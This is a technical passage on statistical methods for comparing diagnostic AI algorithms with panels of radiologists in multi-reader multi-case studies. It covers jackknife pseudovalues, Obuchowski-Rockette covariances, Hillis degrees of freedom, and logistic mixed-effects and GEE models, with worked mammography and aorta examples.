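Christodoulou and colleagues warn about researchers who test several models on the same cases and report the best. A p-value calculated for the best model alone doesn't account for the others, so this practice can produce false significance even in large samples, but the flukes are bigger in small ones. Suppose five versions of a system each have a true sensitivity of 80%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.4 because they share cases. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, counting only the variation that the five don't share. The best version will therefore score about 84.7% on average with 60 positive cases, and about 81.5% with 600.

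### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Low power causes a different problem, even in well-conducted studies. With a standard error of 6 points, a difference has to reach 11.8 points to be significant. If the AI's true advantage is 6 points, the study can reach significance only by overestimating it almost twofold.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overestimate among significant results the exaggeration ratio. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that it always grows as power falls. For a true difference Δ and a standard error s, the average significant result is approximately

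Δ + s × φ(1.96 − Δ/s) / Φ(Δ/s − 1.96)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ, as before, the area to the left. The approximation ignores significant results in the wrong direction. The table uses their full formula, which includes these and averages the size of the difference regardless of its direction.

| True difference (points) | Power | Average significant difference (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results in the wrong direction |
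|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 14.4 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 6 | 17% | 14.9 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 12 | 52% | 16.6 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 16.8 | 80% | 18.9 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

The values in the third column barely change. A study of this size that finds a significant difference will report something like 15 points whether the true difference is 3 points or 12, so the reported figure is very weak evidence of how much better the AI is.

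Van Zwet and Cator proved that when power is 50% or less, the usual confidence interval also contains the true value less often than it should among significant results. In the table, the interval contains the true difference in 84% of significant studies when that difference is 6 points, but in only 60% when it is 3 points.

Such low power is common in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) put the median power of the clinical trials it examined at 13%, which corresponds to an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9. The significance test still works as intended, and the average over all studies, significant or not, is correct. The exaggeration appears when editors, authors or readers consider only the significant ones.

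Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be false, even when the error rate is exactly 5%. Suppose the AI and the readers are equally good in half of all comparisons and differ in the other half. If studies have 80% power, about 6% of the significant results are false. If they have 17% power, the share rises to 23%, because the studies detect fewer real differences but produce the same number of false results.

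### Enriched test sets

The obvious remedy is to add more positive cases, most easily by making disease more common in the test set than it is in practice. Hupse and colleagues included 80 cancers in their 200 mammography cases, enough for a confidence interval of about ±9 percentage points at a sensitivity of 80%. If one patient in 100 had cancer, 200 unselected cases would contain about two cancers, and each of the study's nine radiologists would have had to read 8,000 cases for the same precision.

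But readers may not behave in an enriched study as they do at work. Like the readers in the VIPER experiments, they may answer "yes" more readily when cancers are common, presumably because they come to expect disease. An algorithm with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust. An enriched study can therefore make readers look more sensitive and more prone to false alarms, relative to the AI, than they would in the clinic.

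Adding more cases or readers won't remove the bias from an enriched test set, because every reader still sees the same unusual mix of cases. Comparisons of AUCs are less affected, because an AUC doesn't depend on a single cut-off. For sensitivity or specificity alone, an enriched test set gives a more precise estimate, but of performance under slightly different conditions from those in clinical practice.

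## Comparing one algorithm with a panel of readers

To compare two kinds of image, statisticians in radiology developed methods in the 1990s that account for variation among both readers and cases. With a small change, these methods can also compare a standalone algorithm with a panel of readers.

An ordinary regression can't analyze a score such as the AUC in this way. To treat patients as a sample, a regression needs an outcome for each patient, but an AUC describes a reader's performance on a whole set of cases. Hillis gives this as the reason why a conventional mixed-effects model, with reader and patient as random effects, doesn't work for such scores. (It does work for yes-or-no readings, which give every patient an outcome.)

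### Two methods from the 1990s

In 1992, Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz got round the problem by constructing an outcome for each patient. They used the jackknife, a method that leaves out one case at a time and recomputes the score. If a reader's AUC is θ on all K cases and θ(−k) without case k, the "pseudovalue" of case k is

K × θ − (K − 1) × θ(−k)

Suppose a reader has an AUC of 0.850 on 200 cases, and it rises to 0.852 when one case is left out. The pseudovalue of that case is 200 × 0.850 − 199 × 0.852 = 0.452, which is far below 0.850 because the reader did badly on the case. The method then runs an analysis of variance on the pseudovalues as if they were ordinary measurements.

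Pseudovalues aren't quite ordinary measurements, since any two of them share almost all their data. In *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Dev Chakraborty, who also wrote *Standalone CAD*, accepts this criticism. He thinks the method still works for AUCs calculated directly from the ratings, but would not rely on it for other scores.

Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette took a different approach in 1995. They kept the readers' scores as the data and let the error term represent the cases. In their model, the score of reader j with image type i is

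θ_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

Here μ is the overall average, τ_i is the effect of the image type and R_j is the reader's general skill. The term (τR)_ij is whatever that reader gains or loses with that type of image in particular, and ε_ij is the error from this set of cases. An ordinary analysis of variance assumes that the errors are independent. Here they are correlated, because every score comes from the same patients. The model therefore has three covariances:

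- Cov1, for the same reader with different types of image
- Cov2, for different readers with the same type of image
- Cov3, for different readers with different types of image

*A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (Hillis, 2005) showed that the two methods, which look unrelated, give identical results if they use the same accuracy measure, the same way of estimating covariances and the same degrees of freedom.

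Degrees of freedom measure how much information went into a standard error. When there are few, the standard error is uncertain, and the test widens its confidence interval to compensate. Obuchowski and Rockette's original formula gave too few. Chakraborty ran their test on 2,000 simulated studies in which no difference existed. A 5% test should have found a difference in about 100 of them, but this one found none. Hillis (2007), in *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods*, proposed a new formula that can be used with either method. With Hillis's formula, the test found a difference in the intended 5% of Chakraborty's simulations.

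### Subtracting the algorithm's score

These methods expect every reader to read every case twice, once with each type of image. In a standalone comparison the readers read each case once and the algorithm supplies one more set of ratings. *Standalone CAD* deals with this by subtracting the algorithm's score from each reader's score on the same cases. Nine readers give nine differences, and the model for reader j's difference is

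d_j = δ + R_j + e_j

where δ is the average advantage of readers over the algorithm in the whole population. As before, R_j is the amount by which reader j's true performance exceeds the readers' average. The error e_j comes from the choice of cases. Its variance is Var, and the shared-case covariance between two readers' errors is Cov2.

The jackknife estimates both quantities. The analyst leaves out the first case, recomputes the scores of the algorithm and all the readers, and subtracts. The analyst then puts the case back, leaves out the next one and repeats the calculation. After all K cases, each reader has K differences, and the estimated covariance between readers j and m is

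((K − 1)/K) × Σ (d_j(−k) − average of d_j(−k)) × (d_m(−k) − average of d_m(−k))

where the sum runs over the cases k. Averaging this over all pairs of different readers gives Cov2. Setting m equal to j and averaging over the readers gives Var.

With J readers, the average difference has variance

σ_R²/J + Var/J + Cov2 × (J − 1)/J

The last two terms together are V, the part that a fixed-reader analysis counts. The first is the reader variance that it leaves out. It would be natural to estimate σ_R² next, but the test doesn't need it. Let S² be the observed variance of the scores across readers. On average, S² equals σ_R² + Var − Cov2, because it includes the true differences between readers and each reader's individual luck with the cases, but not the luck that all the readers share. Substituting S² into the formula gives

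estimated variance of the average difference = S²/J + Cov2

The standard error is the square root of this. The analyst divides the average difference by the standard error and compares the result with a t distribution that has Hillis's degrees of freedom:

(S² + J × Cov2)² / (S⁴/(J − 1))

If the estimate of Cov2 comes out negative, the method sets it to zero.

The degrees of freedom can also be written as (J − 1)/f², where f is the share of the estimated variance that comes from S²/J. When all of the variance comes from S²/J, the test has J − 1 degrees of freedom, like any t-test on J numbers. When most of it comes from Cov2, the test has hundreds of degrees of freedom and the t distribution is practically normal. The table gives the number of standard errors that a 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate.

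| Readers | All variance from S²/J | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.31 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 2.18 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.03 | 1.98 |

In the invented study with four readers and 75 positive cases, the interval of −2.1 to 20.1 points for the AI's lead was calculated as if the spread between readers were known. If the spread is instead estimated from the four readers, and S² and Cov2 equal their expected values, 60% of the variance comes from S²/J and the test has about 8 degrees of freedom. The interval then widens to −4 to 22 points, and the p-value rises from 0.11 to 0.15.

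The formula still treats Cov2 as exactly known, though it is estimated from a limited number of cases, so it can give more degrees of freedom than the study has patients. This usually has little practical effect, because even 30 degrees of freedom would give an interval of 2.04 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

### Nine radiologists and a mammography algorithm

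*Standalone CAD* applies the method to data similar to those from Hupse and colleagues' nine radiologists and 200 cases. The software had an AUC of 0.817 and the radiologists averaged 0.849, a difference of 0.032 in the radiologists' favor. The chapter gives S² as 0.000878, Cov2 as 0.000924 and Var as 0.0014. The standard error that allows for both readers and cases is therefore

√(0.000878/9 + 0.000924) = 0.032

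which is as large as the difference itself. The middle row of the next table is a calculation from the chapter's figures, and the other two rows are its own results.

| What the analysis treats as a sample | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, with cases fixed | 0.010 | 8 | 0.009 to 0.055 | 0.012 |
| Cases, with readers fixed | 0.031 | no limit | −0.030 to 0.093 | 0.31 |
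| Readers and cases | 0.032 | 878 | −0.031 to 0.094 | 0.32 |

A difference of one standard error becomes significant if the calculation ignores variation among cases, but ignoring variation among readers changes almost nothing. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 cases, so recruiting more radiologists would hardly reduce it. Even with an unlimited number of radiologists, the standard error would still be 0.030.

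Readers contribute so little partly because there were nine of them, and partly because their true AUCs were similar. The table in *Standalone CAD* hides this second reason somewhat, because it lists S² in a column headed σ_R², the variance of the readers' true performance. S² is the variance of their observed scores, which also contains measurement error. Removing that error gives

σ_R² = S² − Var + Cov2 = 0.000878 − 0.0014 + 0.000924 = 0.0004

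This is less than half the figure in the table. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.02 between radiologists, close to the spread of true AUCs among the Jordanian radiologists who read chest scans. The label doesn't affect the p-value, since the test uses S² itself, but it would mislead anyone who used the figure as the reader variance when planning another study.

With a σ_R² of 0.0004, a fixed-reader test on these data would have an actual error rate of about 5.5%, according to the inflation formula. The rate would be about 6% with four similar radiologists instead of nine, and about 10% if nine similar radiologists read 2,000 cases instead of 200.

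### The algorithm's score is also an estimate

*Standalone CAD* warns against treating the algorithm's score as a fixed target when testing whether the readers' average differs from it, because the algorithm's score also depends on the choice of cases.

When the nine radiologists and the software each raised false alarms on a fifth of the healthy cases, the radiologists located 71% of the cancers on average and the software located 59%. The radiologists' average has a standard error of 3.9 points, which allows for the choice of both readers and cases. Testing that average against 59% as if the software's score had no error would give a p-value of about 0.003. But the software's score has a standard error of 5.8 points. When the analysis includes this, the difference between the two sides also has a standard error of 5.8 points, and the p-value is 0.04. The standard error of the difference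 is no larger than the software's because both sides read the same cases, so some of their errors cancel.

The chapter also reports the results for other figures of merit:

| Figure of merit | Software | Radiologists | p-value, cases fixed | p-value, readers and cases as samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| Cancers located, false alarms on 5% of healthy cases | 45% | 49% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
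| Cancers located, false alarms on 20% | 59% | 71% | 0.00015 | 0.04 |
| Cancers located, no limit on false alarms | 68% | 78% | 0.00043 | 0.041 |

The AUC gives credit for a high suspicion rating even if the reader marked the wrong part of the breast. The location scores don't, and Chakraborty attributes the smaller p-values in the last two rows to the extra information they use. That is plausible, but a researcher who had not chosen the score in advance could have drawn either conclusion from these data.

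In the 5% row, subtracting the measurement error from S² gives a negative reader variance, which is impossible for a true variance. The radiologists' scores differed less than expected from the jackknife's estimate of measurement error. One likely reason is that 5% of 120 healthy cases is only six, so a few difficult healthy cases determine each reader's threshold. Removing one of them can make the score jump, which makes the jackknife less reliable.

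According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD could work as second reader, Dutch researchers say*, Hupse and colleagues also concluded that the performance difference was "very dependent on the dataset analyzed". The article reports that the software did better than the radiologists on cancers that the original screening had missed, and on healthy women whom the screening had referred for further tests. The interval in an MRMC analysis covers new samples of the same kind of cases, but not a deliberate change in the mix, such as adding more cancers that earlier readers missed.

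### Readers who differ more

Reader variation can matter for AUCs, despite the mammography result. In the aorta study that Smith and Hillis (2025) work through in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, the five radiologists had AUCs between 0.830 and 0.973 on one of the two kinds of image. Treating the readers as fixed gives a 95% interval of 0.849 to 0.945 for their average AUC. Treating both readers and cases as samples widens it to 0.825 to 0.969.

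Removing the measurement error, as in the mammography data, leaves a standard deviation of about 0.05 between these radiologists' true AUCs. That is two and a half times that of the nine mammography radiologists, though an estimate from only five readers is imprecise. Comparing the average of five such radiologists with a fixed target, using the fixed-reader standard error, would give an actual error rate of about 15%. Replacing the fixed target with an algorithm scored on the same patients would probably lower that rate a little, because the standard error would then include the algorithm's sampling error.

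When Smith and Hillis compare the two kinds of image, much of each radiologist's skill cancels, but the choice of analysis still decides which side of 0.05 the result falls on:

| Analysis of the aorta study | Difference in AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readers fixed | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Cases fixed | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Readers and cases as samples | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Readers and cases as samples, smooth ROC curves | 0.041 | 0.13 |

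For the last row, the software fitted a smooth ROC curve to each reader's ratings instead of joining the observed points. One radiologist's ratings separated the patients so well on one kind of image that the fitted curve had an AUC of exactly 1, and the software issued a warning. An MRMC analysis allows for the choice of readers and cases, but its result still depends on how the analyst calculates the AUC.

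### Copying the algorithm's ratings

Before Chakraborty's method, a Dutch group found a way to use the existing software for a standalone comparison. In *A comparison between a deep convolutional neural network and radiologists* (2016), Kooi, Gubern-Merida and colleagues tested a neural network on 398 small mammogram regions, half of which contained a malignant lesion. Four experienced radiologists rated the same regions. The network had an AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists averaged 0.84.

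The program for the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method expected two sets of ratings from every reader. Kooi and colleagues entered the radiologists' ratings as the first set and the network's ratings, repeated four times, as the second, as if four identical readers had used a different kind of image. The p-value was 0.253, so the network's advantage was not significant. *Standalone CAD* reports that one of the researchers, Nico Karssemeijer, asked several experts whether the procedure was valid, and they thought it probably was but weren't sure.

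Chakraborty tried it on the mammography data with nine copies of the software's ratings. It gave the same test statistic and degrees of freedom as the subtraction method for every figure of merit, and the same p-values apart from rounding.

The algebra explains why. For two kinds of image, the Obuchowski-Rockette variance of the average difference is

(2/J) × [MS(TR) + J × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

where MS(TR) measures how much the gap between the two kinds of image varies from reader to reader. Because the copies are all identical, the gap varies only as much as the real readers do, and MS(TR) is exactly S²/2. The first part of the variance is therefore S²/J, as in the subtraction method. In the second part, 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3) equals the Cov2 of the differences. For the AUCs, the copying method gives a Cov2 of 0.000724 and a Cov3 of 0.000262. Twice their difference is 0.000924, which matches the earlier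 figure.

However, the separate variance components are wrong. The copying method estimates the reader variance, σ_R², as zero for all four figures of merit, as if all nine radiologists were equally skilled. In the two-image model, σ_R² represents skill that a reader carries over from one kind of image to the other. Identical copies have no differences in skill to carry over. The real variation between the radiologists appears in the interaction term instead, at half its size. For the AUCs, the interaction variance is 0.0002, half of the 0.0004 obtained by removing measurement error from S².

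Chakraborty therefore advises against using these components to plan the size of another study. He also calls the confidence interval the copying method gives for the algorithm meaningless, but this seems too harsh. The covariance between identical copies is the algorithm's sampling variance, so the interval is an ordinary one for its score on a new set of cases.

### Software and an alternative from the FDA

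Several free programs do these calculations. One is RJafroc, Chakraborty's R package, which can compare an algorithm with a panel of radiologists using the subtraction method, the copying method or the version with fixed cases. The package includes the mammography data, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

MRMCaov, the R package that Smith and Hillis describe, implements the Obuchowski-Rockette method with Hillis's degrees of freedom. It treats readers and cases as samples unless the analyst specifies that one is fixed. It can estimate covariances with the jackknife for any figure of merit, or with two faster formulas for AUCs calculated directly from the ratings. The package compares two tests, so an analyst can enter a standalone comparison by copying the algorithm's ratings.

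Google released an open-source Python library in 2022 that uses the same method and can compare an algorithm directly with a panel. It can also test for noninferiority, that is, whether the algorithm's accuracy is no more than a margin set in advance below that of the readers.

The program iMRMC, from Gallas and others at the FDA, estimates the variance of the reader-averaged AUC without resampling. This AUC is an average of many small comparisons, each showing whether a particular reader rated a particular positive case above a particular negative one. Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic. Two comparisons can share a reader, a positive case, a negative case, or some combination of these. Gallas's method estimates how strongly the comparisons in each kind of pair are related and adds up the results to get the variance. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average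 over repeated studies.

An unbiased estimate of a small variance can be negative, though, and then there is no standard error to use. Hillis showed that Gallas's test statistic for two AUCs equals the Obuchowski-Rockette statistic without the rule that keeps the covariance term from going negative. In his simulations of two identical tests, with three readers, 25 diseased cases and 25 healthy ones, about 10% of the variance estimates were negative. Fewer than 1% were negative when the tests differed more. The estimate was also negative in a real study of four radiologists who read 100 X-rays of newborns on film and on a workstation.

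Hillis recommends against Gallas's method because its variance estimates can be negative. This objection is weaker for a standalone comparison, because negative estimates are common when the two things compared are nearly identical, and an algorithm's errors usually differ from a radiologist's. A user would also notice a negative variance, but could not tell by looking at a standard error that it leaves out variation among readers.

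### Three to five readers

A method that allows for both sources of variation might still fail when the panel is very small, because S² is then calculated from only three or four numbers. Hillis tested this by simulating comparisons of two kinds of image, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases. Each rate in the table is an average over 8,000 simulated studies in which both kinds of image had the same average AUC.

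| Readers | Type I error rate, 50 cases | Type I error rate, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 4.5% |

With three readers the rate is 6%, which is slightly too high, and chance in the simulations would not explain the excess. One possible cause is that three readers sometimes happen to have very similar scores, which makes S² too small. A small S² both shrinks the standard error and raises the degrees of freedom. The rate is still far below the 17% that resulted from ignoring reader variation in the invented study with four readers.

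The simulated readers used both kinds of image, so their skill cancels when the two are compared. It doesn't cancel in a standalone comparison, where S² accounts for more of the variance. *Standalone CAD* reports that the subtraction method had the expected error rate with simulated ratings designed to match a real dataset. This supports using the method in studies like the one simulated, but is weaker evidence for using it with a panel of three readers whose skills differ widely.

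With few readers, an analysis that keeps the error rate correct gives a wide confidence interval. If the readers differ a lot and S²/J makes up most of the variance, a difference measured with three readers must exceed four standard errors to be significant. Researchers with such a small panel may reasonably choose a fixed-reader analysis and say so. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a study of an AI model for detecting fractures, took this approach. It tested three physicians with and without the model's help on 116 X-ray examinations, 47 of which showed a fracture. For each examination, the researchers averaged the three physicians' results, and they calculated the standard error from the variation between examinations. They stated that "readers were not resampled" and that the inference was conditional on the physicians who took part.

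Cov2 does not need to be estimated if each reader interprets a separate set of cases and the algorithm is scored on each set. The differences between reader and algorithm then have no cases in common, so Cov2 is zero and S²/J is the whole variance. An ordinary t-test on the differences, which is wrong for shared cases, therefore allows for both readers and cases in this design. When Smith and Hillis recode the aorta data as if each radiologist had seen different patients, they get the same p-value as with the cases fixed, 0.042.

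*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) compared human readers with an algorithm that judges the resolution of magnetic resonance images. The researchers used a pilot study to predict the standard error for different numbers of readers and cases, then chose four readers and 640 cases. No case went to more than one reader. This design gives each reader less to read but requires many more cases with a known answer. With four readers, the t-test has only 3 degrees of freedom.

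Neither design protects against an unusual reader in a small panel. The t distribution assumes that readers' true performances follow a normal distribution, and nobody can check this with four or five readers. In the aorta study, four of the five radiologists gained between 0.018 and 0.047 in AUC with the better kind of image, and the fifth gained 0.100. Without the fifth radiologist, the average gain would have been 0.030 instead of 0.044.

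## Mixed-effects models for yes-or-no readings

Clinicians often answer only yes or no, so there is no AUC to analyze, but each reader's answer for each patient can be scored as right or wrong. A logistic mixed-effects model uses who gave an answer and which patient it was about to predict the probability that the answer is right.

### The terms of the model

The analyst fits one model to the positive cases, where "yes" is right and the average is sensitivity, and another to the negative cases, where "no" is right and the average is specificity. If p_jk is the probability that reader j is right about case k, the model is

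log(p_jk / (1 − p_jk)) = β₀ + β₁ × AI_j + u_j + c_k

The left side is the log odds. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Any number the right side produces converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

- β₀ is the log odds of a right answer for a typical reader on a case of typical difficulty.
- AI_j is 1 for the algorithm and 0 for a clinician, so β₁ is the algorithm's advantage over a typical reader.
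- u_j is reader j's skill relative to the typical reader. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_u².
- c_k is how easy case k is, with mean zero and variance σ_c².

The two β terms are fixed effects, and u_j and c_k are random effects. The random effects are crossed because every reader reads every case.

When a study tests only one algorithm, β₁ describes only the tested version of that algorithm. The data contain no information about how algorithms vary, so the algorithm should have no u_j. If an analyst lists the algorithm as a fifth reader and gives every reader a random effect, the model gives the algorithm the same random variation in skill as a radiologist. In the invented study with four readers and 75 positive cases, that would raise the standard error from 5.7 points to 9.8. Recruiting more radiologists could never bring it below 8 points, the standard deviation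 between individual readers. In the R package lme4, the analyst can avoid this mistake by writing the reader term as (0 + human | reader), where "human" is 0 for the algorithm.

The single case term c_k implies that the same cases are hard for the algorithm and the clinicians. If they aren't, less of the case variation cancels in the comparison. In the invented study, the correlation between any two of the five scores was 0.4. If the correlation between the algorithm and each radiologist were only 0.2, the case part of the standard error would rise from 4 points to 5, and a model with one case term would not capture most of that increase. A second case term that applies only to the algorithm would correct this, though one answer per case gives little information about that term.

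*Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints* (2020), by the FDA statisticians Song, Xu and Xiong, presents a fuller model with random interactions between reader, case and type of image. A standalone comparison doesn't provide enough data to estimate all of these interactions. Each reader sees each case once, so an analyst can't separate the reader-by-case interaction from the ordinary chance in a yes-or-no answer.

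Studies of assisted reading need a different random term, for how much each reader gains from AI, because the reader intercept u_j cancels when each reader is compared with and without AI. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) used the Obuchowski-Rockette method for its main analysis and logistic mixed-effects models, with random intercepts for reader and case, for its secondary analyses. A model with only those random terms is close to a fixed-reader analysis of the effect of AI assistance, even though it includes a random effect for reader.

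### Odds ratios and average sensitivity

The software reports β₁ on the log scale, and exp(β₁) is an odds ratio for one reader and one case. This odds ratio does not convert directly into a difference in average sensitivity. Suppose β₀ is 2, σ_u is 0.7, σ_c is 2 and the odds ratio is 2. With these values, the readers' sensitivities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, as in the invented study.

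| | Radiologists | Algorithm | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reader, cancer of typical difficulty | 88.1% | 93.7% | 2.0 |
| Average over readers and cancers | 76.7% | 84.5% | 1.65 |

The averages are lower because hard cancers can lower a probability of 88% much more than easy ones can raise it. The odds ratio for the averages is also closer to 1. Statisticians call the first row conditional and the second marginal. R-bloggers' *Late anniversary edition redux* (2018) uses simulated data to show that both kinds of model are valid but estimate different quantities.

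To get the second row from the model, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over the distributions of u_j and c_k. Song and colleagues warn that some investigators skip this step and convert the fixed effects alone, which can give a badly biased sensitivity. In this example, skipping the averaging would give a sensitivity of 88% for the radiologists instead of 77%.

Even when β₁ = 0, the algorithm's average sensitivity can differ from the radiologists'. In the same example, it would be 77.5%, 0.8 points above the radiologists' average. This is because the model compares the algorithm with a radiologist in the middle of the distribution, whose sensitivity is slightly higher than the average across all radiologists. The gap is harmless here, but it grows as readers differ more.

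Odds ratios can also make small differences look large. In *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* (2026), a study of monitor quality in emergency departments, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.99 times as high on one kind of monitor as on another, although the model-based accuracies were 98% and 94%. A comparison of AI with clinicians is easier to judge if, as well as the odds ratio, it reports the two average sensitivities and their difference, with an interval.

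### Analyzing sensitivity without a logistic model

The Obuchowski-Rockette method handles sensitivity like any other figure of merit, using only the positive cases. The older Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method becomes simpler because sensitivity is an average, so the pseudovalue computed by leaving out a case equals that case's original zero or one. The method is then an ordinary analysis of variance on right and wrong answers, and the objection that pseudovalues share their data no longer applies.

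Song and colleagues reviewed six methods for yes-or-no data: these two, the Obuchowski-Rockette method with Hillis's degrees of freedom, Gallas's U-statistics, a bootstrap and the logistic mixed-effects model. They listed the strengths and limits of each but ran no simulations, so the review has no type I error rates. They object to the first three mainly because a confidence interval for sensitivity can extend above 100%. The logistic model avoids this, but its fitting procedure may fail to converge. *Generalized linear mixed models for multi-reader multi-case studies of diagnostic tests* offers a compromise for AUCs. It uses one score per reader, as Obuchowski and Rockette did, and adds a transformation that keeps the true values between 0 and 1.

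The U-statistics method needs no model of how skill or difficulty is distributed, but Song and colleagues note that its estimates can vary more than those of model-based methods. According to Gallas (2024), its software, the iMRMC package, accepts studies with missing readings and designs in which not every reader reads every case.

Generalized estimating equations (GEE), which have no random effects, are a more common choice in recent papers. The analyst models the average probability of a right answer for each side of the comparison, puts answers that may be correlated in the same cluster, and calculates a "robust" standard error from the variation between clusters. The resulting odds ratio is marginal, so it corresponds directly to the average accuracies.

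Standard GEE allows only one kind of cluster, so the analyst has to cluster by either case or reader and treat the other as fixed. In standalone comparisons, clustering by reader also puts the algorithm in a cluster by itself. The model fits that cluster's average exactly, so its deviation is zero and the standard error includes no uncertainty about the algorithm's score.

Most published examples cluster by patient. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* clustered this way and tested for any difference among two experts and three models. *Diagnostic accuracy of CBCT versus digital radiography for early detection* (2026), which compared two ways of imaging bone loss around dental implants, also clustered by patient, then added each observer's identity as an adjustment factor. The odds ratio stayed at 0.51, with the same interval. This is still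 a fixed-reader analysis, because it doesn't allow for the observers who might have taken part instead.

*Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* (Bosbach, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) compared ten human readers with ten runs of ChatGPT-4.0 on 23 written radiology reports. ChatGPT chose the right diagnosis 95.7% of the time and the readers 86.5%. Generalized estimating equations (GEE), with answers clustered by case, gave an odds ratio of 3.43 for a correct diagnosis by ChatGPT compared with the readers (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 11.02, p = 0.038).

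That p-value comes from a z-test, which assumes that the standard error is known, but here it is estimated from 23 clusters. A t-test with 21 degrees of freedom (the 23 cases minus the two estimated averages) gives a p-value of 0.051. Even this may be too low, because robust standard errors also tend to be too small with so few clusters.

Bosbach and colleagues also compared majority votes. The majority of the readers and the majority of the ChatGPT runs were both right on 21 cases, and each was right on one case that the other got wrong, which gives a p-value of 1.00. This doesn't contradict the first analysis, because the vote compares the model with ten readers as a group, and voting corrects many individual mistakes.

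When the researchers also accepted second-choice diagnoses, ChatGPT was right every time and the logistic model could not be fitted properly. If one side makes no errors, its estimated odds of being right are infinite and β₁ has no finite estimate. This can easily happen when a good algorithm is tested on a few dozen positive cases.

Conditional logistic regression removes the case effects by comparing answers only within matched sets. Seungjae Lee, Sowon Jang and Woojoo Lee published a version for reader studies in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2026. It is available in the R package MRMCbinary, documented in Lee and Lee's manual, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Analysis of Binary Diagnostic Tests* (2026). The package requires every reader to read every case with every type of image. Its score test is equivalent to McNemar's test for two types of image and to Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's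 test, for more than two.

The manual's example is the aorta study, which had 45 patients with a tear and 69 without. The manual converts the radiologists' five-point ratings to yes or no by counting 3 ("unsure") and above as "yes". For specificity, the package models false positives, so a positive coefficient means worse specificity. A user who overlooks this would reverse the conclusion.

Unlike the mixed-effects model, conditional logistic regression needs no assumption about how difficulty is distributed across patients. But it has no term for variance between readers, so its conclusions apply only to the readers in the study. In a standalone comparison of an algorithm with four radiologists, an analyst could enter the algorithm as a fifth reader and use Cochran's Q to test whether any of the five differ. A significant result might mean only that one radiologist is worse than another.

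### When the reader variance comes out as zero

A mixed-effects model accounts for the choice of readers through the variance σ_u², which it estimates from the readers in the study. With four readers, it estimates this variance from only four numbers, each of which also contains measurement error.

On the scale of sensitivities, the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, gives roughly

estimated reader variance = (J − 1)/J × S² − measurement error

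where S² is again the observed variance of the J readers' scores. If the result is negative, the software reports zero. The model then has no reader variation left in it, and its p-value is that of a fixed-reader analysis. Some programs print a warning about a "singular fit", but someone reading the paper can't tell unless it reports the variance.

The table applies this formula to the invented study with 75 positive cases. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, excluding the part that all readers share. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores and a known case variance, so its results approximate those of a logistic model. The two error-rate columns use a standard deviation of 8 points between readers.

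| Readers | Zero estimate, readers differ by 8 points | Zero estimate, readers differ by 4 points | Error rate, mixed-effects model with z-test | Error rate, fixed-reader test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 49% | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% | 9% | 17% |
| 6 | 4% | 25% | 7% | 13% |

With four readers, the mixed-effects model removes about two-thirds of the excess false positives. The rest come from studies where the estimated reader variance is zero, in which the error rate is the full 17%, and from studies where the estimate is above zero but too small. On average, maximum likelihood recovers only about 70% of the true reader variance in this study.

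A larger test set makes zero estimates rare but doesn't solve the problem. With four readers and 300 positive cases, only about 2% of studies would have a zero estimate, yet the error rate of the z-test would rise to about 14%. Differences between readers then account for most of the uncertainty, and the z-test doesn't allow for how imprecisely those differences are estimated from only four readers.

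A zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that readers are equally good. Bosbach and colleagues found a correlation within readers of about zero and concluded that future studies would gain more from extra cases than from extra readers. But an accuracy of 86.5% measured on 23 cases has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so true differences of 4 or 5 points between readers would be hard to detect. Half of the "readers" in their estimate were also runs of the same model.

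Some analysts test whether the reader variance is significantly above zero and drop the reader term if it is not. With three to six readers, this test has so little power that they will often drop a real effect.

### Degrees of freedom and the bootstrap

The simplest correction is to replace the z-test with a t-test, but choosing the degrees of freedom is difficult. Using J − 1, or 3 for four readers, is safe but too conservative when most of the uncertainty comes from the cases. In the invented study, this choice would cut the error rate from 9% to about 1%.

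Hillis's degrees of freedom are less wasteful. With the subtraction method, they give an error rate of about 6% for the four readers' sensitivities, by the same approximation. This is close to what Hillis found in simulations of AUCs with three readers. The method uses S² itself, so it can't set the readers' contribution to zero. This makes it a better choice than a logistic model with a z-test for a small panel and a simple comparison of sensitivities. But it assumes that readers' scores are roughly normal, which is doubtful when sensitivities are close to 100%.

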